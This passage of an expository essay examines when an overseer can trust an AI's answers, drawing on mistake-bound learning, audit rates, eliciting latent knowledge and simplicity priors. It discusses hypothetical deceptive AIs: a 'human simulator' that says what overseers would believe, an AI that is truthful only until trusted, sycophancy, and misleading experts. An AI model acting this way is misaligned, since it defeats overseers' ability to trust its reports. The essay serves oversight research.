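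With a finite list of rules, the overseer can meet these conditions by following the remaining rules only when they all agree about an answer. If any two disagree, the overseer asks for a check and crosses out the rules that were wrong. Each check removes at least one rule, so 1,024 rules require at most 1,023 checks.

The worst case can happen. In the difficulty example, suppose the questions arrive in the order 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the AI answers each one correctly. Each check rules out only one limit, so the overseer has to check 1,023 answers in a row. An overseer who used halving on the same questions would make at most ten mistakes. The table compares three assumptions about the AI, each producing 1,024 rules.

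| What the overseer assumes | Most mistakes with the best guessing method | Most checks if no mistakes are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right up to one unknown difficulty | 10 | 1,023 |
| Always right or always wrong on each of ten topics | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong on exactly one of 1,024 topics | 1 | 1,023 |

The number of checks needed depends on how much each one reveals. With ten topics, one check settles a whole topic. If one topic among 1,024 is bad, a clean check clears only the topic it tested and leaves the other 1,023 in doubt.

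*Knows What It Knows* and *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) both show that if a cautious overseer guesses wherever it would have asked for a check, its limit on checks becomes a limit on mistakes. A low limit on mistakes does not guarantee a low limit on checks, since the table shows that a class with a mistake bound of 1 can require 1,023 checks.

A good description of the problem can still save many checks. Li and colleagues imagine a bar owner with n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible groups, and an owner who memorised results might have to see every one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so an owner who crosses out the pairs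 that each result rules out needs at most 379 observations.

Random errors slow learning. If the AI is right about a topic with some fixed probability, one check is no longer enough to settle the topic. To estimate that probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, Li and colleagues' method requires (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) checks. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 738 checks per topic.

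The promise of no mistakes holds only if the true rule is on the list. Suppose the AI is right up to difficulty 700, except on easy questions about newborn doses. No rule in the difficulty class allows for this exception. If the remaining rules all accept a false answer about a newborn, the overseer doesn't check it. The overseer learns that the list was incomplete if checks ever eliminate every rule, but errors made when the rules agree go unchecked and so can't eliminate any.

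Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the best rule is wrong on up to l questions. For some finite classes of rules, any overseer who asks for only finitely many checks can be forced to make at least l mistakes. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the overseer can be forced to make at least l + d. So an AI with 50 unpredictable exceptions could cause at least 50 mistakes, however carefully the overseer used the rules.

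### Trading mistakes for checks

Allowing even one mistake can save hundreds of checks. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that an overseer who may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) checks for a list of N rules.

For example, with 1,024 rules and one mistake allowed, the overseer follows the majority if fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and otherwise asks for a check. Each check removes at least 32 rules, so at most 32 checks can come before the first mistake. When the overseer makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than 32 rules remain. The overseer then asks for a check whenever the remaining rules disagree, which takes at most 30 more checks. The total stays below 64, compared with 1,023 if no mistake is allowed.

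Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a well-known puzzle. Someone has two eggs and wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, they would have to go up one floor at a time. With two, they can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to search the floors they skipped. In a building with n floors, this takes about √(2n) drops. The same strategy reduces the overseer's 64 checks to about 45.

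The best number of mistakes to allow depends on their cost. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) measures total cost as the number of mistakes plus c times the number of abstentions, where c is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of a mistake. The table assumes a check costs $10 and a mistake $1,000.

| Mistakes allowed | Most checks needed | Highest total cost |
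|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | $10,230 |
| 1 | 64 | $1,640 |
| 2 | 30 | $2,300 |
| 4 | 20 | $4,200 |
| 10 | 0 | $10,000 |

At these prices, the overseer does best to risk one mistake. If a mistake cost $1 million, checking until all the rules agreed would be by far the cheapest option. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the learner that knows what it knows as the extreme case in which a mistake has an infinite cost and an abstention has a finite one.

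The overseer may also care which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose the AI draws on ten databases, some of them corrupt, and an answer is wrong exactly when it uses at least one corrupt database. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corrupt databases. Sayedi and colleagues give a method for problems of this form. The overseer rejects any answer that uses a database known to be corrupt and accepts any answer that uses only databases known to be sound. Otherwise, if the answer uses exactly one database in doubt, the overseer asks for a check, which shows whether that database is corrupt. If the answer uses two or more databases in doubt, the overseer rejects it.

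If the assumption about the databases is correct, the overseer never believes a false answer. Its only possible mistake is to reject a true one, and each such mistake clears at least two databases. The overseer therefore makes at most five mistakes. The maximum number of checks starts at ten and falls by two with each mistake.

### When mistakes stay hidden

These trade-offs assume that the overseer learns of every mistake. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the overseer learns the truth after every question, whether or not it asked for a check. In practice, an overseer that believes a false answer may never find out that it was false. It then crosses out no rules and can repeat the mistake indefinitely. The method that requires unanimity doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the results of checks the overseer asked for.

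Random checks restore a weaker guarantee. Suppose the overseer uses halving on the list of 1,024 rules, but after each prediction it checks the answer only with probability p. Each mistake has probability p of being caught, and ten caught mistakes are enough to identify the true rule. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 10/p, which is 200 if the overseer checks 5% of answers and 1,000 if it checks 1%. This limit doesn't grow with the number of questions, although the number of checks does. If p is zero for some kind of question, the formula gives no limit for that kind.

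The overseer needs more checks or makes more mistakes if no rule on the list is exactly true. In label-efficient prediction, the overseer chooses which rounds to check, and theorists count how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule on the list. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, checks and excess mistakes can both be held to a growth rate of T^(2/3) for T questions, but not both to a lower one. For a million questions that is about 10,000 of each, up to a constant factor. The share of wrong predictions still approaches that of the best rule, but the number of excess mistakes has no fixed limit.

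Sometimes the overseer's decision determines whether it learns the truth. Theorists call this apple tasting, since a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. A company that runs the code an AI writes will often discover whether it works, but it learns nothing from code it throws away. With the ten databases, an overseer that never checked the answers it rejected could go on rejecting answers from two sound databases forever. To avoid this, it has to check some of the answers it intends to reject.

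Li and colleagues show the same trap in a route-finding problem. Each stretch of road has a cost, and a traveller wants the route with the lowest total cost out of three. The middle route costs 13 and the top route 12. After one trip along the middle route, the traveller fits a plausible formula to the costs seen so far and estimates the top route at 14. The traveller therefore takes the middle route every time and never learns that the estimate was wrong. A traveller who recognised that the data did not determine the top route's cost would try it once and discover that it is lower.

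### Weighting the rules

Halving gives every rule one vote, but an overseer may find some rules more plausible than others. A Bayesian overseer gives each rule a prior weight and updates the weights after each check. The list can then be infinite, as long as the weights add up to 1. One popular scheme gives simpler rules more weight.

Let w be the prior weight of the true rule, and let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities that the overseer gave to each finding just before learning it. Multiplied together, they give the overseer's prior probability of the whole series of findings. That probability is at least w, because the true rule has weight w and predicts the whole series with certainty. Taking logarithms gives

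ln(1/p₁) + ln(1/p₂) + … ≤ ln(1/w).

The squared error of a prediction, (1 − p)², is never larger than ln(1/p), so the total squared error is also at most ln(1/w), however many checks the overseer makes. If the AI errs partly at random, the true hypothesis gives only probabilities, and the same limit applies to the expected total of the squared differences between the overseer's probabilities and the true ones.

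With 1,024 equally weighted rules, ln(1/w) is about 6.9. An overseer who always predicts the likelier outcome makes a mistake only when it gave the truth a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum, so it can make at most ten mistakes, the same number as with halving. If the overseer believes only answers it considers at least 99% likely to be right, each false answer it believes adds at least ln 100, or 4.6, so it can believe at most one false answer. If it requires a probability above 1,023/1,024, it never believes a false answer. With equal weights, this is the same as waiting for all remaining rules to agree.

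The sum includes only rounds in which the overseer learned the truth, so an overseer could be 99% sure of a million unchecked answers, and wrong about all of them, without exceeding the limit. If the overseer checks each answer at random with probability p, the expected total squared error over all answers, checked and unchecked, is at most ln(1/w)/p. For the 1,024 rules and p = 5%, this is about 139.

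*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) interprets the weights as degrees of trust in a group of experts. A version of the limit holds even if no expert is exactly right. The overseer's total logarithmic loss, the sum of ln(1/p), exceeds that of any given expert by at most ln(1/w), where w is that expert's initial weight. But if the truth has no weight, the overseer's trust may shift back and forth between experts forever, and events it considers 90% likely may not happen 90% of the time.

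### Learning where each adviser is reliable

An overseer may have several AI advisers, each reliable on some questions and biased on others. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study this situation. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action and sees feedback only on the action it chose. In their version, the decision-maker sees a situation x, described by d features, and picks one of several actions. A group of evaluators, who may be people or AIs, then score the action a. The score from evaluator m is

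y = R(x, a) + βₘ(x, a) + noise,

where R is the true value of the action and βₘ is the evaluator's bias. An evaluator might have no bias about arithmetic but agree with whatever the user believes about politics. Ghasemi and Crowley call an evaluator trustworthy in a situation if its bias there is at most ε for every action. The decision-maker never observes R directly. With probability p on each round, it receives an audit, which reveals whether the chosen action was good. The aim is to keep regret low, which is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best action.

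Scores alone are not enough to tell which action is better. Suppose that in some situations 80% of evaluators favour action A and 20% favour action B. The scores would be the same whether the majority were honest and A were better or the minority were honest and B were better. No average or median can distinguish these cases, so in at least one of them regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This argument, from the paper's introduction, is sounder than the formal proof. In the proof, the biased majority gives the same scores in both cases while the honest minority changes its scores, so the two cases would not look identical.

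Audits can distinguish the cases only if they occur in the disputed situations. If those situations make up 1% of rounds and the decision-maker audits 5% of rounds, a useful audit occurs about once in 2,000 rounds.

Ghasemi and Crowley's method estimates a trust score between 0 and 1 for each evaluator from the features of the situation, and updates these estimates only after audits. It weights the evaluators' scores by trust and uses them to estimate the value of each action. It then picks the action whose estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty is highest, which makes it more likely to try actions it has little data on.

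The guarantee for this method depends on three assumptions:

- **Realizability.** The true boundary between the situations where an evaluator is trustworthy and those where it is not must belong to the class of boundaries that the method considers. This class must also have a finite VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of situations that the class can divide into trusted and untrusted in every possible way. For straight boundaries in d dimensions, V is d + 1.
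- **Informative audits.** After an audit, the method labels each evaluator as trustworthy or not in that situation. The label must be right more often than chance by some fixed margin.
- **Visible bias.** If the method wrongly trusts a biased evaluator, the bias must affect its estimates. Ghasemi and Crowley reason that a bias with no such effect would be harmless.

Under these assumptions, the regret after T rounds is, with high probability, at most

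Õ(√(TV/p)) + Õ(d√T) + εT,

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The term with p is the cost of learning whom to trust, and the term with d is the cost of learning which actions are good. Both grow more slowly than T, so their contribution per round tends to zero. The contribution of εT does not, because the method accepts a bias of up to ε from evaluators it considers trustworthy. The result is a vanishing error rate if ε is zero, but never a known safe date. The proof also appears to omit a cost. It counts the loss on each round when the method trusts a biased evaluator, but not the damage that the biased scores do to later estimates.

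The analysis also shows that wrongly trusting an evaluator does more harm than wrongly distrusting one. Trusting a biased evaluator permanently distorts the estimates, even with more data of the same kind, whereas distrusting an honest one only wastes data and slows learning. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust.

The simulation used to test the method had 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest. Three were truthful in half of all situations and reversed their scores in the other half. The remaining five gave almost the top score to every action. The method's regret levelled off near 100, while regret kept growing at a steady rate for methods that used the average or the median score, and the median did worse than the average.

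When the simulation audited fewer than about 1% of rounds, the method failed to learn where each evaluator was reliable. Its performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then levelled off, so Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that auditing 1 interaction in 20 is enough.

These percentages probably don't carry over to other settings. The bound on regret per round depends on the number of audits, pT, not on the percentage alone. In a run of 5,000 rounds, the length of one of the paper's other tests, 1% is only 50 audits to fit 20 weights for each evaluator, and 5% is 250. In a run of a million rounds, 1% is 10,000. The simulation also used artificial data and a fixed mix of evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley describe a comparison method that learns from audits alone, but they don't mention how it performed when they discuss the results, so it is unclear how much the evaluators'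 scores added.

### Trusting a flawed expert

Misplaced trust can leave a learner worse off than it would be with no expert. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that doesn't know which of several actions is best. The learner sees the outcomes of an expert's actions but not the actions themselves. A naive learner assumes that the expert always takes the best action, and updates its beliefs accordingly.

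This works very well if the assumption is true. One set of simulations had 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, and the best action in the true world always produced the same outcome. After seeing five of the expert's outcomes, the learner made no further errors in any run. In other simulations, the best action produced the same pattern of outcomes in every possible world, so the learner learned nothing from watching the expert.

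If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the naive learner may still find the truth, but more slowly. A deceptive expert can do more harm by mixing in outcomes that fit a different world. Once the share of misleading outcomes passes a threshold, the naive learner becomes "confidently wrong", and more data makes it more certain of the wrong world. In the simulations, a sufficiently deceptive expert left the learner with more regret than it would have had with no expert data.

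Jarne Ornia and colleagues address this by treating the expert's reliability as another unknown. The learner starts with a prior over how often the expert takes each action, and updates it together with its beliefs about the world. It then estimates whether the expert's next outcome or its own would reveal more about the best action, and learns from that one. The researchers tested this with an expert who took the best action half the time and a random action otherwise. Where the expert's outcomes differed between worlds, the naive learner's regret stayed high, while the learner that modelled the expert detected the problem and switched to learning from its own experience.

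The remedy assumes that the expert's behaviour doesn't change and that the expert can't fabricate outcomes. An AI that answers in words can fabricate outcomes, and its behaviour may change with every update. The successful learner could also try any action itself and see the result, but an overseer can do this only with questions whose answers it can check.

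## Why a perfect record leaves unchecked questions open

Suppose an overseer has checked 1,000 of an AI's answers, or 10 million, and found no errors. It then asks a question whose answer nobody can check. The argument that the record alone cannot justify belief in that answer has three premises:

1. The checked history contains only checkable questions.
2. For every AI that answers those questions correctly, another possible AI gives the same answers to them and different answers elsewhere.
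3. The history changes the odds between two hypotheses about the AI only through what each hypothesis predicts about the checked answers.

If all three are true, the history cannot favour either AI, however long it grows. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

### The honest answerer and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two such AIs with a story about a vault. An AI operates the vault's many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the owners judge each plan by the security camera footage the AI predicts. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake can look as good on video as one that stops the thief.

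To predict the video correctly, the AI must have worked out that the swap would happen, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train it to answer such questions on simple cases where people are sure what happened.

Two kinds of AI would get every simple case right. The honest answerer, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, reports what the AI has worked out about the vault. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that nobody could recognise on camera, the honest answerer reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

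An honest answerer can be wrong about things it doesn't know, but the human simulator gives a false answer even when the AI has the correct information.

### The history contains only checkable questions

This premise is nearly true by definition, but an uncheckable question can become checkable, for example when a forecast comes due or the overseer pays for an expensive audit of a few answers.

Checking more answers provides real evidence. Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions lie outside the record. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer them, and only one is correct on all 20. An AI that answers in any of these ways could have the same perfect record so far. If the overseer audits five of the questions and the AI gets them all right, the audit rules out 31 of every 32 ways, leaving 32,768. But the odds between the fully correct way and any one of the other 32,767 are the same as before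 the audit.

Christiano and colleagues consider how a series of better checks would affect the human simulator. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result, knowing things that the watchers miss. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while a watcher looks for signs of numbers 12, 17 and 90. An AI that simulates the watcher now gives wrong answers, and its errors show up in the record.

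An AI that simulates a tireless watcher, who looks for all 100 flaws, still passes. It fails only when an attack depends on something no human knows, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors. The overseer could use AI assistants to speed up science, so that people understand more of the possible attacks. Each such improvement rules out one simulator but leaves a better one, in this case an AI that simulates the best-informed person the extra research could produce.

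A human simulator can also pass checks on its forecasts. If it gives whatever the overseer believes today, it will often be wrong about next month's rain, and the overseer will find out. But if it predicts what the overseer will believe once the month is over, its forecasts will be correct.

So the objection succeeds for any question that somebody eventually checks, provided the overseer can wait for the result. If the overseer draws the audited questions at random, the 3/n limit also covers the others it could have drawn. The objection doesn't apply to questions that nobody will ever check. Santos-Grueiro (2026) adds in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that even unlimited data from the same tests doesn't help, and the tests have to cover new kinds of situation.

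Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case and needs little more computation than training the AI did. They find it plausible that explaining everything the AI knows to people would take far more than that, but they don't claim that better checks could never cover what an AI knows.

### Another AI could have the same record

For any AI with a perfect record, we can imagine a rival that differs only in its answer to one uncheckable question. The rival would get the same result on every check.

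Santos-Grueiro states the consequence as a theorem. The theorem concerns an evaluator who observes an AI in a limited set of situations, and two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in those situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Every possible set of test results then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no method that uses only the results can distinguish the hypotheses better than chance. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro defends this assumption by arguing that many hypotheses about a system as complex as a language model fit any finite set of observations.

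The paper illustrates this with an imaginary agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In each of 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the safe bridge. In actual use, half the layouts have no guardrails. Three different agents would pass all the tests:

- One avoids lava wherever it is.
- One depends on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them.
- One tries to take as few steps as possible. It uses the bridge when it sees many guardrails and otherwise cuts through the lava.

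The agent that gets lost has merely learned to rely on the wrong cue, while the one that takes the shortcut is pursuing a different goal. All three agents would produce the same 1,000 test results, so evaluators can't use those results to tell which one they have.

Sam Marks posed a similar problem in 2024 for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Someone receives two classifiers that give the same output for every item in the available data. One performs the intended task and the other performs a different task, and the person has to work out which is which.

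In a small experiment with a real language model, Marks and his co-authors trained a classifier to recognise professions from short biographies. Every biography in the training data described either a male professor or a female nurse, so sorting by gender would give the same results as sorting by profession. The researchers then tried the classifier on a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses. Its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62% of the time.

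The balanced set revealed a problem that no score on the original biographies could have shown. The researchers also found it by looking inside the model, where 55 of the 67 features that contributed most to the output seemed to concern gender. An overseer with only the checked history can't look inside the model.

A natural objection is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. Nobody expects it to produce an AI that is right about everything except questions containing one particular word. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels corrected some of the errors.

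The hopeful view is that honesty is one of these simple patterns. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI that makes money for its owner and answers questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants it to mention the merger. There may be a simple way to translate what the AI knows into ordinary language, and training on questions that people can answer reliably may be enough to find it. According to the post, many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this to work.

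This objection rules out most of the million rivals in the earlier example, but the human simulator is harder to dismiss. An AI that works with people already has to predict them. The post points out that the AI could reuse this ability to predict what the overseer would say, whereas answering honestly might require new machinery to translate its knowledge into words.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes another way an AI could arrive at the same behaviour. An AI might represent the world without any concept of a tree. To answer a question about trees, it could generate the video that a person would see, then find the human description of the scene that best explains the video. Anything the AI knows that doesn't show up in the video would not affect the answer.

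Errors in the training data also favour the human simulator. If the people who label the data make a predictable mistake, an AI that copies the mistake scores better than one that answers truthfully. Harris and colleagues argue that models are likely to learn such errors. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is one example, because it is a simple rule that scores well on much of the training data. Christiano and colleagues don't think it is obvious which of the two AIs training would produce, even if the labels contain no mistakes.

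An overseer who knows how the developer trained the AI may have good reason to start with high odds that it is honest. Those odds come from knowing about the training, and the checked history doesn't raise them. Researchers disagree about whether the honest answerer is the simpler of the two.

### The history counts only through its predictions

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the record on the odds between the two AIs:

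P(honest | record) / P(simulator | record) = [P(honest) / P(simulator)] × [P(record | honest) / P(record | simulator)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Under both hypotheses the AI passes every check, so every finding of "right" has a probability of 1. After n checks, the likelihood ratio is 1ⁿ/1ⁿ, which is 1 for any n. An overseer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of honesty therefore has the same odds after 10 million clean checks.

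This can happen even if neither AI is perfect. If both are equally likely to get any given checkable question wrong, the two likelihoods are below 1 but still equal.

The record can still raise the overseer's confidence that the AI is honest by ruling out other explanations. Suppose the overseer also considers a careless AI, which gets 1% of questions wrong at random. The table shows how the overseer's beliefs change if it initially assigns a probability of 40% to the honest answerer, 10% to the human simulator and 50% to the careless AI.

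| Clean checks | Honest answerer | Human simulator | Careless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 58.6% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.004% |
| 10 million | 80.0% | 20.0% | practically 0 |

Confidence doubles in both the honest answerer and the human simulator. The odds between them stay at 4 to 1 in every row, so the overseer can never become more than 80% sure of honesty. To reach 99.9%, it would have to start with odds of 999 to 1.

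*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* also reduces the problem to the prior. It compares an honest model with one that mimics people. The two share a world model, reason from it in the same way, and fit the training data perfectly. They differ only in the last step, which turns their conclusions into words. The data therefore cannot distinguish them, and which model is more likely depends on which version of the last step was more probable before seeing the data.

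An overseer who rejects priors altogether has the same difficulty. Suppose the vault AI says the diamond is safe. An honest answerer would say this if the diamond were there, and a human simulator would also say it if a perfect fake had replaced the diamond. The record, the question and the answer are the same in both cases, so a trust rule that uses nothing else must treat them alike. An overseer who follows such a rule will either accept a false answer in one case or reject a true one in the other.

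Someone might reply that an AI can't behave differently on uncheckable questions if it can't tell which ones they are. Its behaviour under checking would then be a good guide to its behaviour everywhere else. Santos-Grueiro makes this precise for an AI that is equally likely to be under test or in use. Let R be which of the two it is, and let Z be everything the AI can observe about its situation. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. For any behaviour, the probability under test and the probability in use can differ by at most

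√(2 × I(Z; R)).

If Z reveals nothing, the AI must behave the same way in both cases. If Z lets the AI guess correctly 51% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.0002 (in natural-logarithm units), and the two probabilities can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the AI can guess correctly 60% of the time, the limit is about 20 points. A 2-point difference could still mean 20,000 extra false answers in a million.

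This reply works well for random audits of similar answers but is much weaker for uncheckable questions, because the question itself is part of Z. A question about the approved dose of a common drug looks very different from a question about what a more powerful AI would do if nobody could stop it. An AI that can read both can usually tell which one people can check.

The human simulator answers every question by predicting what the overseer would believe, so it doesn't need to distinguish questions where the overseer can find out the truth from those where the overseer can't. Its answers are true when the overseer can find out the truth, but may be false otherwise.

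### Ramanujan and other hard cases

Trusting an unexplained source seems reasonable in the case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* says that he produced nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight that he credited to his family's goddess. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct.

Checking such a result can be far easier than finding it. Someone once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that solved all such problems. Here the answer is house 204 of 288. Anyone can confirm that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706 without knowing how Ramanujan found the formula.

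Suppose a mathematician in 1920 had to decide whether to believe one of Ramanujan's unproved theorems. Ramanujan's intuition might have been reliable in general, or only for theorems that other people could prove at the time. His record of proved theorems fits both hypotheses equally well, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

Those odds would have been very high, because Ramanujan's intuition had no apparent reason to depend on what other people could prove. Mathematicians later proved results that had been out of reach in 1920, which ruled out the less flattering hypothesis for those results. So trust in Ramanujan depended on a sensible prior, which later checks supported.

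The prior is less reassuring if the source has a reason to be accurate only while people are checking. Suppose a borrower repays ten loans of $100 and then asks for $10,000. An honest borrower would have repaid the small loans, but so would a swindler who wanted the large one. Repaying ten more small loans wouldn't change the odds between them if the swindler was patient enough to repay those too.

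An AI could in principle follow the same strategy, answering truthfully until people relied on it for something important enough, then giving a false answer. Such an AI is more plausible than one that happens to be wrong about one arbitrary topic, because a single aim explains both its perfect record and its later deception. It differs from an honest AI in its internal workings, and the difference doesn't appear in its answers until the deception begins.

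Waiting for more questions to become checkable may not help. A lender finds out whether a borrower will repay $10,000 only by lending the money. An overseer might likewise discover that an AI's safety advice was false only after an accident.

Another difficulty arises if the overseer's findings themselves depend on trust. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this with a parable about a young mathematician who mentions a surprising theorem. When asked for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has established that her advisor reasons in the same system as she does and states only theorems she has proved. But the advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on through an infinite chain. Everyone in the chain has checked the previous advisor's reliability, but nobody has proved the theorem.

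The chain would look the same if the theorem were false. It contains infinitely many checks, but they all concern a person's reliability, so they provide no evidence about the theorem.

The parable takes place in a world with an infinite past. The post explains that sound systems of mathematical proof already exclude such a chain, because each advisor would have to use a weaker system than her student. Its author expects, without a formal proof, that the chain would then have to end. A more convenient safeguard is to require anyone who passes on a theorem to state how many steps separate them from its proof. If one automated prover displays 1,584 with a theorem, another that relies on it must display at least 1,585. Since the number falls with every step back, the chain must eventually reach someone who proved the theorem.

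An overseer could run into the same problem without an infinite past. Suppose it marks AI A's answers right whenever AI B agrees, and it trusts B only because B has a record of agreeing with A. The history could then contain thousands of answers marked right even though nobody had checked any of them. A counter would expose the circle, because each AI would have to display a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

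A commenter on the post proposes giving each link in a chain some probability of error instead. If each of 100 links is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Doubts would grow with the length of the chain until someone checked the theorem directly. The commenter also suggests letting people demand the proof every so many steps, a test the advisors in the parable would have failed the first time.

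## Preferring the simplest explanation of the record

When two hypotheses fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and an overseer could do the same. "The AI answers truthfully" seems simpler than "the AI answers truthfully wherever someone can check, and otherwise says whatever people would believe". If simpler hypotheses should start with higher odds, the overseer may have grounds to trust answers outside the record, even though the record cannot change the odds between these two hypotheses.

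Theorists measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by the number of bits, or binary digits, in its shortest description in some fixed language. A simplicity prior halves the starting probability for each extra bit, so a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the AI got some of the checked answers wrong, and the overseer wants a rule that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. An overseer who tries enough rules will find one that fits the record by luck. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to such a rule, because the limit assumes that the overseer chose the rule before seeing the results, as they could with "believe everything".

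The Occam bound, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, corrects for this search. Let e be the highest error rate the overseer will accept. A rule with a higher error rate fits m random checks with probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−em). At most 2ᴷ rules have descriptions of K bits, so the probability that any bad rule of that length fits is at most 2ᴷ × exp(−em). To keep this below d, the overseer needs

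m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e.

The same formula applies to rules of every length at once if no rule's description is the beginning of another's, because the weights 2⁻ᴷ then add up to at most 1.

To be 95% confident that a 100-bit rule has an error rate of at most 1%, the overseer needs about 7,200 checks. A rule chosen in advance would need only 300. Each extra bit adds 69 checks, so a rule that takes 100 characters to write, at 8 bits each, needs about 56,000. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need over a trillion.

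The bound works because there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that a bad rule with a short description will fit the record by chance. This doesn't require the world to be simple. An overseer who invented a language in which bizarre rules had the shortest descriptions would get the same guarantee for those rules, provided they chose the language before the checks.

The guarantee is also limited to the pool from which the overseer drew the questions. "Believe every answer" and "believe only answers to checkable questions" are both short rules, and both fit a perfect record. The Occam bound limits each rule's error rate on checkable questions but doesn't show which rule is right. To choose between them, the overseer has to treat simplicity as a reason to believe a hypothesis.

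### Solomonoff induction

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general theory of this kind in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the prior as the result of coin flips. Imagine someone who writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit and then runs it. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

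M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. In the overseer's case, x is the series of findings so far. To predict the next finding, the overseer keeps the programs that match the whole series and adds up the weights of those that continue it with "right" and those that continue it with "wrong".

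The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. That program has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the ln(1/w) limit from online learning becomes K ln 2. The probabilities that the overseer gives to the wrong outcome of each finding add up to at most this limit, however many findings arrive and in whatever order. If K is 100, the total is at most about 69, and an overseer who always predicts the more likely outcome makes at most 100 mistakes.

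Solomonoff induction also gives "the AI is always right" a positive starting probability, because a very short program can print "right" forever. A clean record can therefore confirm the claim, which was impossible under Laplace's prior.

Nobody can run the method exactly, since no computer can determine in general whether a program will ever produce more output. Rathmanner and Hutter treat it as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. File compressors are one example, because a program that finds patterns in data can both shorten the data and predict what follows. The ideal version is still useful for studying trust, because any problem it has can't be due to a lack of computing power.

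A bound on future errors shows how much a record is worth. After n observations, the expected total of future errors, measured by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities, is at most

(K(μ | record) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant,

where μ is the true process and K(μ | record) is the number of bits someone with the record would still need to describe it. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complicated picture, worth about a million bits, that repeats forever. At the outset, the bound allows around a million errors. After one copy, a program only has to repeat what it has seen, so the bound allows very few. If the process will change in a way that the record doesn't reveal, describing the change still takes as many bits as before.

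### Errors that start later

An AI that answers truthfully until question t and falsely from then on has almost the same description as one that is always truthful, except that the description must also specify t. This takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, up to a constant (Hutter 2007, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*). If t is near a million and its digits have no pattern, that is 20 bits for the number itself and up to 9 more to mark where it ends.

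Each clean check on questions asked in order rules out one possible switch date. The prior weight on a switch at the next question is about 2^(−K(n)), which Hutter shows is below 1/n for most n. The weight is somewhat higher at round numbers because they have short descriptions, so an overseer who used Solomonoff induction would trust the answer to question 1,000,000 slightly less than the answer to question 982,093.

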